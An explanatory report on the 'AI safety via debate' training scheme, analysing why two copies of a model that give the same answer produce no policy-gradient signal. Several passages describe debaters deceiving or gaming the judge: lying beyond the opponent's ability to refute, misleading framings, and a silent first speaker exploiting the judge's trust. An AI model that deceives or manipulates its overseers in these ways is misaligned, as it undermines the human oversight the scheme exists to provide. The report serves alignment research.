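# Symmetric AI debate: why two debaters answering the same question can leave training without a signal

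## How a symmetric debate works and how it is trained

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that human supervisors can't answer, and whose answers they can't check, without help. Two AI debaters, usually copies of one model, each answer a question and then argue before a judge, whose verdict is the reward they are trained on. Each debater chooses its own answer, so both may choose the same one. A later objection is that when they do, the debate provides no training signal about which answer is better.

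Debate is a response to the limits of human supervision. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are beyond a person's own skill, but the person can still tell a good result from a bad one, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. On harder tasks, a human judge would miss flaws in the answers. A second AI could point them out, but its criticism might also contain flaws, and so might any criticism of that criticism. Debate turns this regress into a contest in which each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

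### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers, in the paper's wording, "may be the same".
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

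The judge follows an instruction in plain language, such as that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". A convenient way to write the reward is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge, thinking of the weather, leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not considered this, and now leans towards Alaska. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice resigns at this point, Bali wins.

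A debater may not change its answer during the debate, so everything it says in later rounds counts as an argument for the answer it gave at the start. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer, Alaska.

The transcript also leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues accept this because they assume the debaters are strong. If Alice had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it, so her defeat on that line is evidence that she would have lost on the others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a Distill article that called for debate experiments with human participants, gives a second line for the same question, this time about temperature. The debater for Alaska says Bali is too hot, and the other replies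 that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The first then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the second points out that it is January. Alaska loses on this line too, arguably by a wider margin.

The paper argues that the best answer should win because if Alice opens with a poor destination, Bob can beat her by naming a better one, so she can win only by opening with the best. This argument assumes that Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own. If neither hears the other's answer first and the judge ranks destinations correctly, any lesser choice still loses to the best one, so under perfect play both debaters should name the best destination and agree.

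Irving and colleagues wanted both debaters to be free to argue for the same answer, unlike in a courtroom or a debating club, where someone is assigned the wrong side. They preferred this because nobody knows in advance what rewarding a debater for fooling the judge would mean, and because they did not want to train explicitly for deception. Their one machine-learning experiment, on images of handwritten digits, did not give the players this choice, since it assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. Some later descriptions of debate also omit the possibility of agreement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, describes debate as two copies of a model defending alternative responses.

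The 2018 rules have no draws, so the judge must name a winner even when the answers match. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) allows draws, in a side note, and predicts that they will be common between strong debaters if truth wins, because a debater who disagrees with a true statement would lose. Such a draw is the judge's verdict, whereas *tie* below means a debate in which both debaters give answers with the same meaning, even if the wording differs, whatever the judge decides.

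### Why the answers matter more than the arguments

After training, nobody has to run the debate. The model receives a question and states its answer, and the procedure can stop there, after the second of the five rules. Irving and colleagues compare the debate to other components that reinforcement learning uses only during training, such as a network that estimates how much reward to expect. They also mention that a model could still rehearse a debate internally to strengthen its answer.

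Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had run debates between human debaters, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a single debate gives no particular reason to believe the winning answer, because the losing side may have failed to raise the criticism that mattered. Debate is meant to provide a training signal, so that a model that has practised winning debates for a while ends up giving correct answers.

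Training therefore has to improve the model's *policy*, the probability distribution over outputs that its weights define. Let π(a|q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q. Training might make the model much better at arguing without changing π(a|q), and users would then get the same answers as before.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so both the 2018 paper and Barnes envisage a second model that learns to predict their verdicts and provides most of the rewards. Barnes adds that this model needs new human verdicts as the debaters improve and their debates change.

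### One network on both sides

The two debaters normally share one set of weights, an arrangement called self-play that had already produced very strong programs for Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. Self-play is particularly important in debate because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute. Identical weights keep them equally strong. Self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically, since a beginner faces a beginner and every improvement on one side makes the other side's task harder. Training can start from an untrained network, though Barnes considered it more efficient to start from a language model such as GPT-3, which has already learned much about the world from text.

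Because the debaters share weights, their opening answers are draws from the same distribution π(a|q) if neither sees the other's answer. Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and inclinations, so only the randomness of sampling can make one say Alaska and the other Bali.

The theory behind debate explains little about this stage. Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version in which an algorithm with a modest time budget replaces the human judge. Optimal play then settles any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The theorem applies to debaters who already play optimally, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no known theory explains why self-play should lead to optimal play. They describe a possible bad cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how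 to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a copy that has drifted back into lying. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper, also cautions that self-play has worked well in practice but has no theoretical guarantee.

### How a verdict changes the answers

Training uses verdicts to update the model's weights through a *policy gradient*, the change to the weights that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model samples some outputs, each output receives a reward, and the update raises each output's probability in proportion to its reward. *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, derives this rule and adds a common refinement, which is to subtract a *baseline*, typically the expected reward, from each reward. This does not alter the update's average direction, but an output that does as well as expected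 then causes no change, and one that does worse becomes less likely. In a debate between two copies, the rewards of +1 and −1 already average to zero, so a simple example needs no baseline.

Suppose the model has three possible answers to the vacation question and gives Alaska with probability 60%, Bali with 30% and Hawaii with 10%. Each answer has a number called a *logit*, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the exact update when training adjusts the logits directly. If a sampled answer has probability P and earns reward A, its logit changes by η(1 − P)A, where η is a small number that sets the step size. Every other answer's logit changes by −ηPA, where P is now that answer's own probability. The changes sum to zero, so the update can only shift probability from some answers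 to others.

Let η be 0.1. One copy draws Alaska, the other draws Bali, and Bali wins the debate. Both draws came from the same network, so the network receives both updates:

| Answer | Probability before | Logit change from Bali's win | Logit change from Alaska's loss | Total change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 60% | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 55.7% |
| Bali | 30% | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.10 | 34.0% |
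| Hawaii | 10% | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 10.3% |

One verdict has moved about four percentage points of probability from Alaska to Bali. Hawaii's logit is unchanged, and its probability rises slightly only because Alaska lost a little more than Bali gained. The debate compared only Alaska and Bali, and that comparison is the only information about answers in the update. If Bali is the better choice and wins most debates, many such updates will make it the model's usual answer.

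A real language model is more complicated. It writes its answer as a string of word fragments, and the same weights produce its logits for every question, so training on an answer about Bali may also change what the model says about Portugal. A debater's opening answer and all its later statements also receive the same reward of +1 or −1. If a debater chooses the right destination but loses because it argues badly, training makes the right answer less likely along with the bad arguments. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the general problem that a single outcome is a noisy estimate of how good each earlier action was. Training addresses this by averaging over many debates, which works for the answers as long as the better one wins more often than it loses.

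### Two meanings of "symmetric"

The word *symmetric* has caused some confusion in this literature, because researchers have applied it to separate features of the game.

In the 2018 paper, symmetry concerns the debaters' relative strength and the order of their turns. Shared weights make the debaters equally strong, but speaking first might still be an advantage or a disadvantage, and Irving and colleagues list three remedies. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, which may be noisier or harder to learn. They could play two debates and swap who speaks first, which gives the judge twice as much to read. Or the judge could award compensating points, as Go does for the second player, if judges can give graded scores. The paper's other variants give each debater access to the other's internal activations, assign every step to a fresh pair of agents, or replace win and loss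 with a score between −1 and 1. None of these variants includes a rule for debaters who give the same answer.

OpenAI's rules of early 2020 made the two roles even more alike, in response to a different worry. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on debates between people over short, tricky physics problems. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater often gained control of how the judge approached the problem. They would break the question down in a misleading way, then make claims that were each true but led, within that framing, to the wrong conclusion. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this argument than when they had built a case of their own. The group also worried about the order of moves and about attack having an advantage over defence.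 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had raised the latter as a known phenomenon in competitive policy debate.

Under the new rules, both debaters therefore move at the same time, and each builds an argument and attacks the other's. In each round, a debater writes two to four supporting claims within 250 characters and then objects to parts of the opposing argument. The opponent concedes or challenges each objection, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. In the group's worked example, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 and the other claims that there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, then to whether one or two of them lie between 5 and 10. The judge's decision on that last question settles the whole debate.

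This kind of symmetry does not prevent or repair a tie. Under these rules, a tie on the original question could not arise, because each person's position was set before the debate began. Barnes and colleagues foresaw a different way for training to lack a gradient. A judge might reward only complete honesty over dishonesty, and give a partly dishonest debater no credit for becoming less dishonest.

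A debate may leave both answers open and let the debaters argue freely, as in 2018, or fix their positions and regulate the arguments closely, as in 2020, but the two features can also occur separately. Ties depend on the debaters being free to choose their answers. Here, a *symmetric debate* is one in which both debaters answer the same question under the same rules and neither sees the other's answer first, however they go on to argue.

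## The argument that agreement starves training

The objection grew out of *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski, 2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Abram Demski wanted instructions for human judges that would make truthfulness the best strategy for fully trained debaters, reward improvement in poor debaters, and be realistic for a person to follow in both cases. The discussion in the comments led to a dilemma about the opening answers. If the debaters answer in turn and must differ, the judge can guess which one is wrong before the argument starts. If they answer at the same time, they will often give the same answer.

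### Answering in turn

Demski had understood debate as a game in which one debater answers first, the other hears that answer, and a tie counts as a win for the first. If Alice answers first and names Bali, and Bali is the best destination, Bob gains nothing by agreeing. His best option is to name a worse destination that he can make sound better. The 2018 rules don't treat ties this way, but Demski saw a reason to do so, since two debaters who both recommend Bali don't help training find a better destination.

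A judge can also reason that, if training has worked, the first answer is nearly always the better one, and will then favour it before reading any arguments. Under Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the starting odds on the second answer by how many times more likely the evidence would be if that answer were the better one than if the first were. A judge who is 95% confident in the first answer starts at 19 to 1 against the second, so the second speaker needs evidence with a ratio above 19 to win.

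| Evidence for the second answer | Belief in the second answer, starting from 50% | Belief in the second answer, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 10% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 50 to 1 | 98% | 72% |

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply the same rule to a judge who hears independent arguments. Each argument adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose each argument for the second answer doubles that answer's odds and the first speaker says nothing. Four arguments multiply the odds by 16, which is not enough to change the judge's mind, and the judge changes sides at the fifth.

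Such a judge may still be very accurate. If the first speaker is right 95% of the time, a judge that votes for the first speaker without reading the debate is also right 95% of the time. But the reward then hardly depends on what the debaters say, so little stops the first speaker's answers from getting worse.

Demski illustrated this with a comic debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The second debater says the total is 91 and splits the list into halves that sum to 50 and 41, so that an opponent who disagrees can challenge one of the halves. The first debater says 92 and declines to explain. It wins after pointing out that judges trust first speakers and that an explanation would only give the opponent something to attack.

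Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied in the thread with a convention under which this tactic fails. The judge assumes that a debater could have defended any statement the opponent leaves unchallenged, so a debater who gives reasons beats one who gives none. This defeats the silent first speaker only if judges follow the convention even when they already have a strong opinion about who is right. Demski's third requirement was about this. He also suggested hiding the order of the answers from the judge, which would remove the judge's prior but leave the second debater defending a worse answer.

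The signal may also be poor early in training, for a different reason. Demski considered a judge who votes for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. When both debaters are bad, neither's claims are credible, and catching one in a lie is weak evidence that the other is right. A debater who starts to argue better may therefore get no reward for it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought designers could get past this stage by first training the system on debates between humans.

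In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski described a further problem with a game that is intended to end with one debater giving the best answer and the other telling a plausible lie. If designers had a tool that could detect deliberate deception inside a neural network, they would want to penalise any deception they found. In this game, the penalty might prevent training from making any progress, because one of the players is supposed to deceive.

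### Answering at the same time

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that designers can and probably should make the game symmetric, and pointed to OpenAI's rules of early 2020. After reading them, Demski noticed that they address a different problem. Simultaneous answers would remove the judge's prior, since neither debater would pick first. But Demski objected that it would then be hard to get two different answers. Late in training, both debaters should have converged on the same good answer, and early in training they may agree anyway because they are the same network.

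He also considered pushing the two answers apart without favouring either debater, but rejected this because it would push both debaters away from the best answer, so both would probably be lying. That objection applies to a method that makes each debater less likely to give its preferred answer, but not to discarding the pairs of answers that match. If a model gives the best answer 90% of the time and designers discard the matching pairs, at least 94% of the remaining debates have the best answer on one side.

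Vojta Kovařík, first author on the 2019 paper, suggested in the thread that ties might be acceptable. The debaters could answer simultaneously, or the second could at least be allowed to repeat the first one's answer, and matching answers would lead to a draw by default. He admitted that this "doesn't make for a very good training signal", but thought it might have better equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

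Kosoy proposed a scoring rule with the same effect. The judge states a probability p₁ that the first answer is correct and a probability p₂ that the second is. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂ and the second receives p₂ − p₁. Two debaters with the same answer both receive zero. She asked whether both would then be honest at equilibrium, the end point of training. Demski's reply was about how training gets there. He said the rule was undesirable because a tie would provide no training signal.

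### What holds at equilibrium

Kovařík and Carey's model supports Kosoy on the end point. Both debaters know all the relevant facts, choose answers simultaneously, take turns arguing, and receive rewards between −1 and 1 that sum to zero. Let v(a, b) be the expected reward of a debater with answer a against answer b when both argue as well as possible. If a random draw decides who argues first and the rules treat both debaters alike, then swapping the answers swaps the rewards, so v(b, a) = −v(a, b). When the answers are the same, this becomes v(a, a) = −v(a, a), so v(a, a) = 0.

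A tie therefore gives each debater a reward of zero. That is still better than losing, so if the best answer beats every other, neither debater has a reason to switch to a different one.

Kovařík and Carey do not discuss identical answers as a separate case. When the debaters' rewards are equal, their rule outputs one of the two answers at random, which makes no difference if the answers match. But one of their results implies that perfect debaters would always tie in debates where the answers are probabilities and the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, of limited strength, about a yes-or-no fact. They prove that these debates have only one equilibrium answer, the probability the judge will hold after hearing the strongest evidence from each side, so both debaters would give that answer.

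Demski later accepted the general point. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he wrote that he had expected simultaneous players to randomise, since a debater who matches its opponent can't win. He had missed that if a worse answer loses, both players prefer a draw. Shah's broader argument in the same discussion assumes that the honest answer rests on a finite tree of claims, that a person can check the smallest of them, and that the debate can run long enough to reach them. Under these assumptions, an honest debater wins at least half the time, and no debater can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game.

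Demski still doubted that the worse answer would always lose. Perhaps every argument, honest or not, has some reply that will convince the judge for the moment. The verdict then depends on who speaks last, and the worse answer draws on average, just as the better one does. Honesty remains an equilibrium, but a weak one, since a debater who abandons it loses nothing. Shah responded that some honest arguments will have no convincing dishonest reply, and that if every honest argument has one, no scoring rule based on a judge can separate honesty from dishonesty.

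### What a learner can find on the way

Kovařík and Carey analyse only optimal play, so these results don't explain how a network that starts with poor answers would reach the equilibrium. If ties are worth zero, two debaters who both name the worst destination receive the same reward as two who both name the best.

Kosoy did not think this would stall training. Rewards run from −1 to +1, and she saw no reason for a learning algorithm to stay at zero when other strategies might earn more. This is right about an algorithm designed to try alternatives, but a basic policy gradient tries other answers only as often as the current policy produces them. After a tie, a different answer can still win a later debate and become more likely. However, if the model gives one answer 99% of the time, its two copies disagree in only about 2% of debates.

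Kosoy conceded that ties may also provide less feedback about arguing, because debaters who agree have no incentive to find flaws in each other's answers. In Kovařík and Carey's simplest game, each argument reveals one fact about the world, and a debater's reward is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. If both debaters give the same answer, the two distances are equal, so no argument can change either debater's reward. The 2018 rules require a winner, so two debaters who both chose Bali would still compete, but only over who makes the better case for Bali.

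Kosoy also doubted that symmetry would fully protect the judge. She suggested that as the answers improve, a judge might get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments. That would recreate the problem of the trusted first speaker, except that the judge would trust both debaters.

Turn-taking has an advantage here if the second debater may concede. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski describes a game in which a debater who convincingly defeats the previous statement gains one point, the opponent loses two, and either may resign. When the first answer is very good, the second debater should resign at once, which gives about as little information as a tie. Demski acknowledged that early resignations leave less data for training the later stages of a debate. He expected the training of answers to suffer less, because a second debater who has heard a poor first answer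 gains by attacking it. In a symmetric debate, a poor answer faces a better one only if the other copy happens to produce it.

### Whether agreement means that training is finished

Shah's most direct reply in the 2020 thread was that ties become too common only when they no longer matter. Shah argued that designers could discard debates with matching answers and sample again, and that if nearly all answers match, they are "probably done with training". Demski answered that agreement is not a reliable sign that the answers have become good, because two copies of one network can agree from the beginning.

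Simple arithmetic supports Demski. Suppose a model answers Alaska 97% of the time, Bali 2% and Hawaii 1%. Two copies will agree in about 94% of debates. If the figures for Alaska and Bali were reversed, the copies would agree just as often. The rate of agreement depends on how concentrated the policy is, not on which answer is most likely.

Agreement is better evidence if the policy began with varied answers and the better ones won many debates. Shah's inference is reasonable for a model with that history, but much weaker for one that was nearly certain before its first debate. Starting from human debates, as Kosoy suggested, could help a model argue, but both copies might then start with the same human misconception.

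Even perfect debaters can agree on a wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey give an example with three hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The question is whether an odd number of switches are on, and debaters may answer 1 for yes, 0 for no, or any number in between. Each debater can reveal two facts. The judge's belief stays at ½ until all three switches are visible, because the last one could always change the result. A debater who defends the truth can reveal only two switches, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge finishes at ½, so the answer ½ beats the truth, and both debaters should give it. If each debater could reveal three facts, the truth would win.

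Demski also thought that training might remove variety before the answers were good. If designers added random noise to make the copies differ, the network might learn to ignore it, since the noise contains nothing useful. Training could also remove variety when the copies actually disagreed, if the right answer were too rare, if most departures from the usual answer were much worse, or if the model could not yet defend the right answer.

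Under the update rule from the earlier vacation example, the first two conditions can be enough for a while. Suppose the model answers Alaska 90% of the time, Antarctica 9% and Bali 1%, that Bali is best and Antarctica worst, and that the better answer always wins. Alaska faces Antarctica in about 16% of debates. With the same step size as before, one such debate raises Alaska to 91.6% and lowers Bali to 0.92%, although neither debater mentioned Bali. Bali wins and gains probability whenever only one of the copies draws it, but this happens in only about 2% of debates. On average, Bali loses about 0.009 percentage points per debate.

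This decline reverses once Antarctica has nearly disappeared, provided that Bali still comes up often enough to win some debates. By then Alaska is more dominant and ties are more frequent. If the model also argues badly for Bali, so that Bali loses to Alaska more often than it wins, the decline never reverses.

Shah saw this as an exploration problem, the difficulty of getting a learner to try enough alternatives, and expected simple machine-learning tricks to solve it. He suggested importance sampling, which deliberately chooses differing answers and corrects for that choice, and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers and fades as training progresses. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work, and elsewhere in the thread called his concern fixable but "a bit fiddly". He did not retract his claim that agreement is poor evidence of good answers. Nobody in the discussion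 cited a training run that showed how often debaters agree too early.

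## What a tie does to the gradient

Shah and Demski argued about ties but did not calculate how much training is lost to them. The policy-gradient rule is enough to work this out. The derivation below is original to this report, but each step is standard.

Fix a question q, and let the two copies independently draw answers a and b from π(a|q), or π(a) for short. Let W(a, b) be the average reward for answering a against an opponent who answers b, when both debaters argue as the current model does. W(a, b) is the counterpart of v(a, b) in Kovařík and Carey's model, but for imperfect debaters. Like v, it changes sign when the answers are swapped, so W(a, b) = −W(b, a).

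### Why the two updates cancel

The symbol ∇log π(a) stands for a gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to make answer a more likely as fast as possible. For each sampled answer, training moves the weights in this direction, multiplied by the answer's reward. If the first debater receives a reward of R, the second receives −R. Both updates go to the same network, so the total is

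R [∇log π(a) − ∇log π(b)].

Averaging over everything the debaters might say, and over how the judge might rule, replaces R with W(a, b).

If a and b are the same answer, the two gradients are identical and the bracket is zero, whatever the value of R. The rules of Irving and colleagues still require a winner. The judge might flip a coin or reward the better speaker, but either way the updates from the win and the loss cancel. Suppose both copies answer Alaska in the earlier example, where Alaska has a probability of 60%, Bali 30% and Hawaii 10%, and the step size is 0.1. The win raises Alaska's logit by 0.04 and lowers Bali's by 0.03 and Hawaii's by 0.01. The loss reverses these changes, so all three logits end where they started.

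The same expression occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning. REINFORCE leave-one-out is a policy-gradient method that uses the other samples' rewards as the baseline for each sample. For two samples z₁ and z₂ with rewards f(z₁) and f(z₂), the update is ½[f(z₁) − f(z₂)][∇log p(z₁) − ∇log p(z₂)], as *Insertion Based Sequence Generation with Learnable Order Dynamics* (2026) derives. In this method each sample has its own score and the algorithm subtracts one from the other, whereas a debate judge compares the two samples directly. Two identical samples produce no update in either case.

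The gradients cancel only if both copies receive the same input. If the second debater's input includes the first one's answer, Bali, its probability of saying Bali is a different function of the weights, and the two gradients no longer match. Under the turn-taking rule Demski had in mind, a tie counts as a win for the first debater, so a tie trains the model to be more likely to say Bali when it goes first and less likely to repeat it when it goes second.

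The cancellation also depends on training both copies. If a designer trains one copy against a frozen one, a coin-flip win on a tie pushes the model towards Bali and a coin-flip loss pushes it away, but these pushes average to zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general principle that the expected value of ∇log π(a) over the policy's own draws is zero, so a reward unrelated to the answer has no effect on average. It still adds noise, which makes the useful part of the update harder to detect.

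### The disagreement rate

Since ties contribute nothing, a question's expected gradient comes entirely from debates in which the answers differ. The *disagreement rate* D(q) is the probability that two independent draws give different answers to question q. Two draws both give answer a with probability π(a)², so D(q) = 1 − Σπ(a)², where the sum runs over all possible answers. It follows that

expected gradient = D(q) × expected gradient when the answers differ.

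For the policy that gives Alaska 60%, Bali 30% and Hawaii 10%, D(q) is 54%. For the more confident policy from the earlier argument, which gives them 97%, 2% and 1%, D(q) is about 6%, so only about 60 of 1,000 debates on the question would carry any information about which answer is better. The judge, or the model that predicts the judge's verdicts, would still have to assess all 1,000 unless the designers filtered out the ties.

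### One right answer and one wrong answer

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the model gives the right one with probability p. The *margin* m is the average reward, from −1 to 1, that the right answer earns in a debate against the wrong one. A margin of 0.5 means the right answer wins 75% of these debates.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)). (With a separate logit for each answer, as in the vacation example, each change in the log-odds would be twice as large.) If the log-odds increase by a small amount δ, the log-probability of the right answer rises by about (1 − p)δ and the log-probability of the wrong answer falls by about pδ.

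For one debater, two cases matter:

- With probability p(1 − p), it gives the right answer against the wrong one. Its average reward is m, and its average gradient is m(1 − p).
- With the same probability, it gives the wrong answer against the right one. Its average reward is −m, and its average gradient is (−m)(−p), or mp.

The expected gradient is therefore p(1 − p) × [m(1 − p) + mp], which simplifies to m·p(1 − p). The copies disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected gradient when they disagree is m/2, whatever the value of p. With a margin of 0.5, the figures are:

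| Probability of the right answer | Disagreement rate | Expected gradient for one debater | Expected gradient when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.005 | 0.25 |

A disagreement moves the log-odds equally far whether the right answer is rare or common, but disagreements happen less often when it is rare. When the debaters each have a 1% chance of giving the right answer, the expected gradient is about 25 times smaller than when they each have a 50% chance.

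Ties increase the number of debates needed to train the model, especially when the right answer starts out rare. With a step size of 0.1 and both copies in training, each disagreement raises the log-odds of the right answer by 0.1 if it wins and lowers them by 0.1 if it loses, so a margin of 0.5 gives an average gain of 0.05. Raising the right answer's probability from 1% to 50% requires a gain of about 4.6, which takes about 92 disagreements on average. Because most debates are ties, the model needs about 1,200 debates to get those 92 disagreements. If the right answer starts at 0.1%, the model needs only about 140 disagreements, but about 11,000 debates to get them. As the starting probability p falls, the number of disagreements needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of debates grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

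The first and last rows have the same disagreement rate, which illustrates Demski's point that you can't tell from agreement alone whether the debaters are both right or both wrong. A tiny gradient does little harm when the model is right 99% of the time, because there is little left to learn, but when it is right only 1% of the time, the model keeps repeating the wrong answer.

A better judge only partly compensates. If the judge is perfect and the model can always defend the right answer, m is 1, and at p = 1% the expected gradient is about 0.01. With a judge who favours the right answer in only 55% of debates, the expected gradient is larger, at 0.025, if the two answers are equally likely.

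### Published theory on vanishing gradients

Most published analysis of this problem concerns a model that receives a fixed reward for each answer, with no opponent. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected gradient for an answer's logit as π(a)[r(a) − r̄], where r(a) is the answer's reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. In a debate, r(a) becomes the average reward of answer a against another copy of the model, and r̄ is zero because the copies' rewards cancel. In the two-answer example, the right answer's average reward is (1 − p)m, since it receives nothing from ties. The formula gives m·p(1 − p), as above.

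Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, the policy always converges to the best answer. After t steps, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best answer during training. If c is 50%, this limit is 4/t. If c is 1%, it is 10,000/t. These are upper limits, so training may be faster. In the two-answer example, the time grows with 1/p rather than 1/p². But training on sampled debates only estimates the gradient, so even eventual convergence is less certain than in the proof.

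*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a worse possibility for decision problems with many states. The same method can take exponential time or longer to make substantial progress on these problems. Intuitively, this is again because the best action's probability is close to zero. This worst case does not apply directly to a debater's opening answer, because the debater chooses it in a single decision.

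With three or more answers, a high disagreement rate does not guarantee a useful gradient. Mei and colleagues give an example in which the best answer has a reward of 5, two others have a reward of 4, and the policy rarely gives the best one. Suppose its probability is 2%, and the others have 48% and 50%. The gradient with respect to the three logits then has a length of only 0.024. In a corresponding debate, the right answer always wins and the two wrong answers are evenly matched. The copies disagree 52% of the time, but the right answer faces a wrong one in only 4% of debates. The other disagreements are between the two wrong answers, and their effect on the gradient averages to zero.

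A debate between two wrong answers could still help if one is closer to the truth and the judge can recognise which. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Julian Michael says that how to choose between such answers in a way that pushes the model in the right direction is "a little bit underexplored".

Disagreements can also temporarily lower the best answer's probability, as happened to Bali when the model's main alternative to Alaska was Antarctica. Mei and colleagues calculate when this must end for three answers with fixed rewards. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, once the best answer is at least four times as likely as the worst, its probability can only rise.

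### Language models and small differences in reward

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis from single logits to whole networks. It proves that the expected gradient for a prompt cannot exceed a constant times s^(2/3), where s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs. The constant depends on the output's length and on how strongly the network's logits respond to its weights. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so the gradient can vanish while the model's answers are still poor.

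Applying this to a debate requires using an answer's average reward against another copy. The raw verdicts would be misleading because a judge who flips coins on ties makes rewards vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the answers. In the two-answer example with a margin of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average reward is 0.25 when the right answer has a 50% probability and 0.05 when it has a 1% probability. Between these cases, the theorem's upper limit falls by a factor of about three, which understates the drop in the actual gradient, a factor of 25.

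A similar result holds for PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm widely used to train language models. Adam, a standard optimiser, does not solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts. A prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little to the update compared with the others.

Shah had described ties as an exploration problem. Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested whether better exploration would be enough, using small image and text classifiers. These had so few labels that the researchers could calculate the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, even though the exact gradient took every label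 into account. Supervised training, which shows the model the correct label, succeeded quickly.

They also prove, for a simple linear model, that reinforcement learning takes time that grows at least as fast as 1/s², while supervised training takes time proportional to at most log(1/s). The two-answer debate has the same contrast, since the number of debates needed grows with 1/p and the number of disagreements needed grows with log(1/p). So the answers could improve quickly if the designers could obtain disagreements without waiting for them.

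Two copies of a model still tie when their wording differs but their recommendation is the same. A model can phrase its recommendation in hundreds of ways and recommend Alaska in almost all of them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues consider it unlikely, except in extreme cases, that a language model's output would be nearly deterministic, but this concerns the exact text of the output, so it doesn't make such ties unlikely.

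A later paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), connects the theory to the disagreement rate more directly. It expresses the variance of the reward as half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent draws. If both draws give the same answer, their average rewards are equal and the pair contributes nothing. Rewards between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so the variance cannot exceed 2D(q). The paper also proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, however accurately the reward ranks the answers.

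The variance in this theorem is an average over the training questions. If the copies always tie on one question but often disagree on others, the weights still change, which may improve the model's answer to the first question. The theorem also assumes that each answer's reward stays fixed throughout training, but in self-play the reward changes with the opponent. The 2023 bound applies to the gradient at a single moment, so it doesn't need this assumption.

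The training signal also shrinks in a related method from *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), in which a model practises revising its answers after reading a debate. As this becomes easier, a growing share of its responses receive zero advantage and so provide no learning signal.

### What a tie can still teach

The cancellation applies only to the opening answers. If the judge must still pick a winner, two debaters who both chose Bali compete to argue for it better, and that practice could help a debater defend Bali against Alaska in later debates.

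Suppose both copies choose Bali, but one writes "Bali" and the other writes "Definitely Bali". The log-probability of each text is the log-probability of choosing Bali plus the log-probability of the wording given that choice. The first term is the same for both texts and cancels. The wording terms differ, so the verdict trains the model's style.

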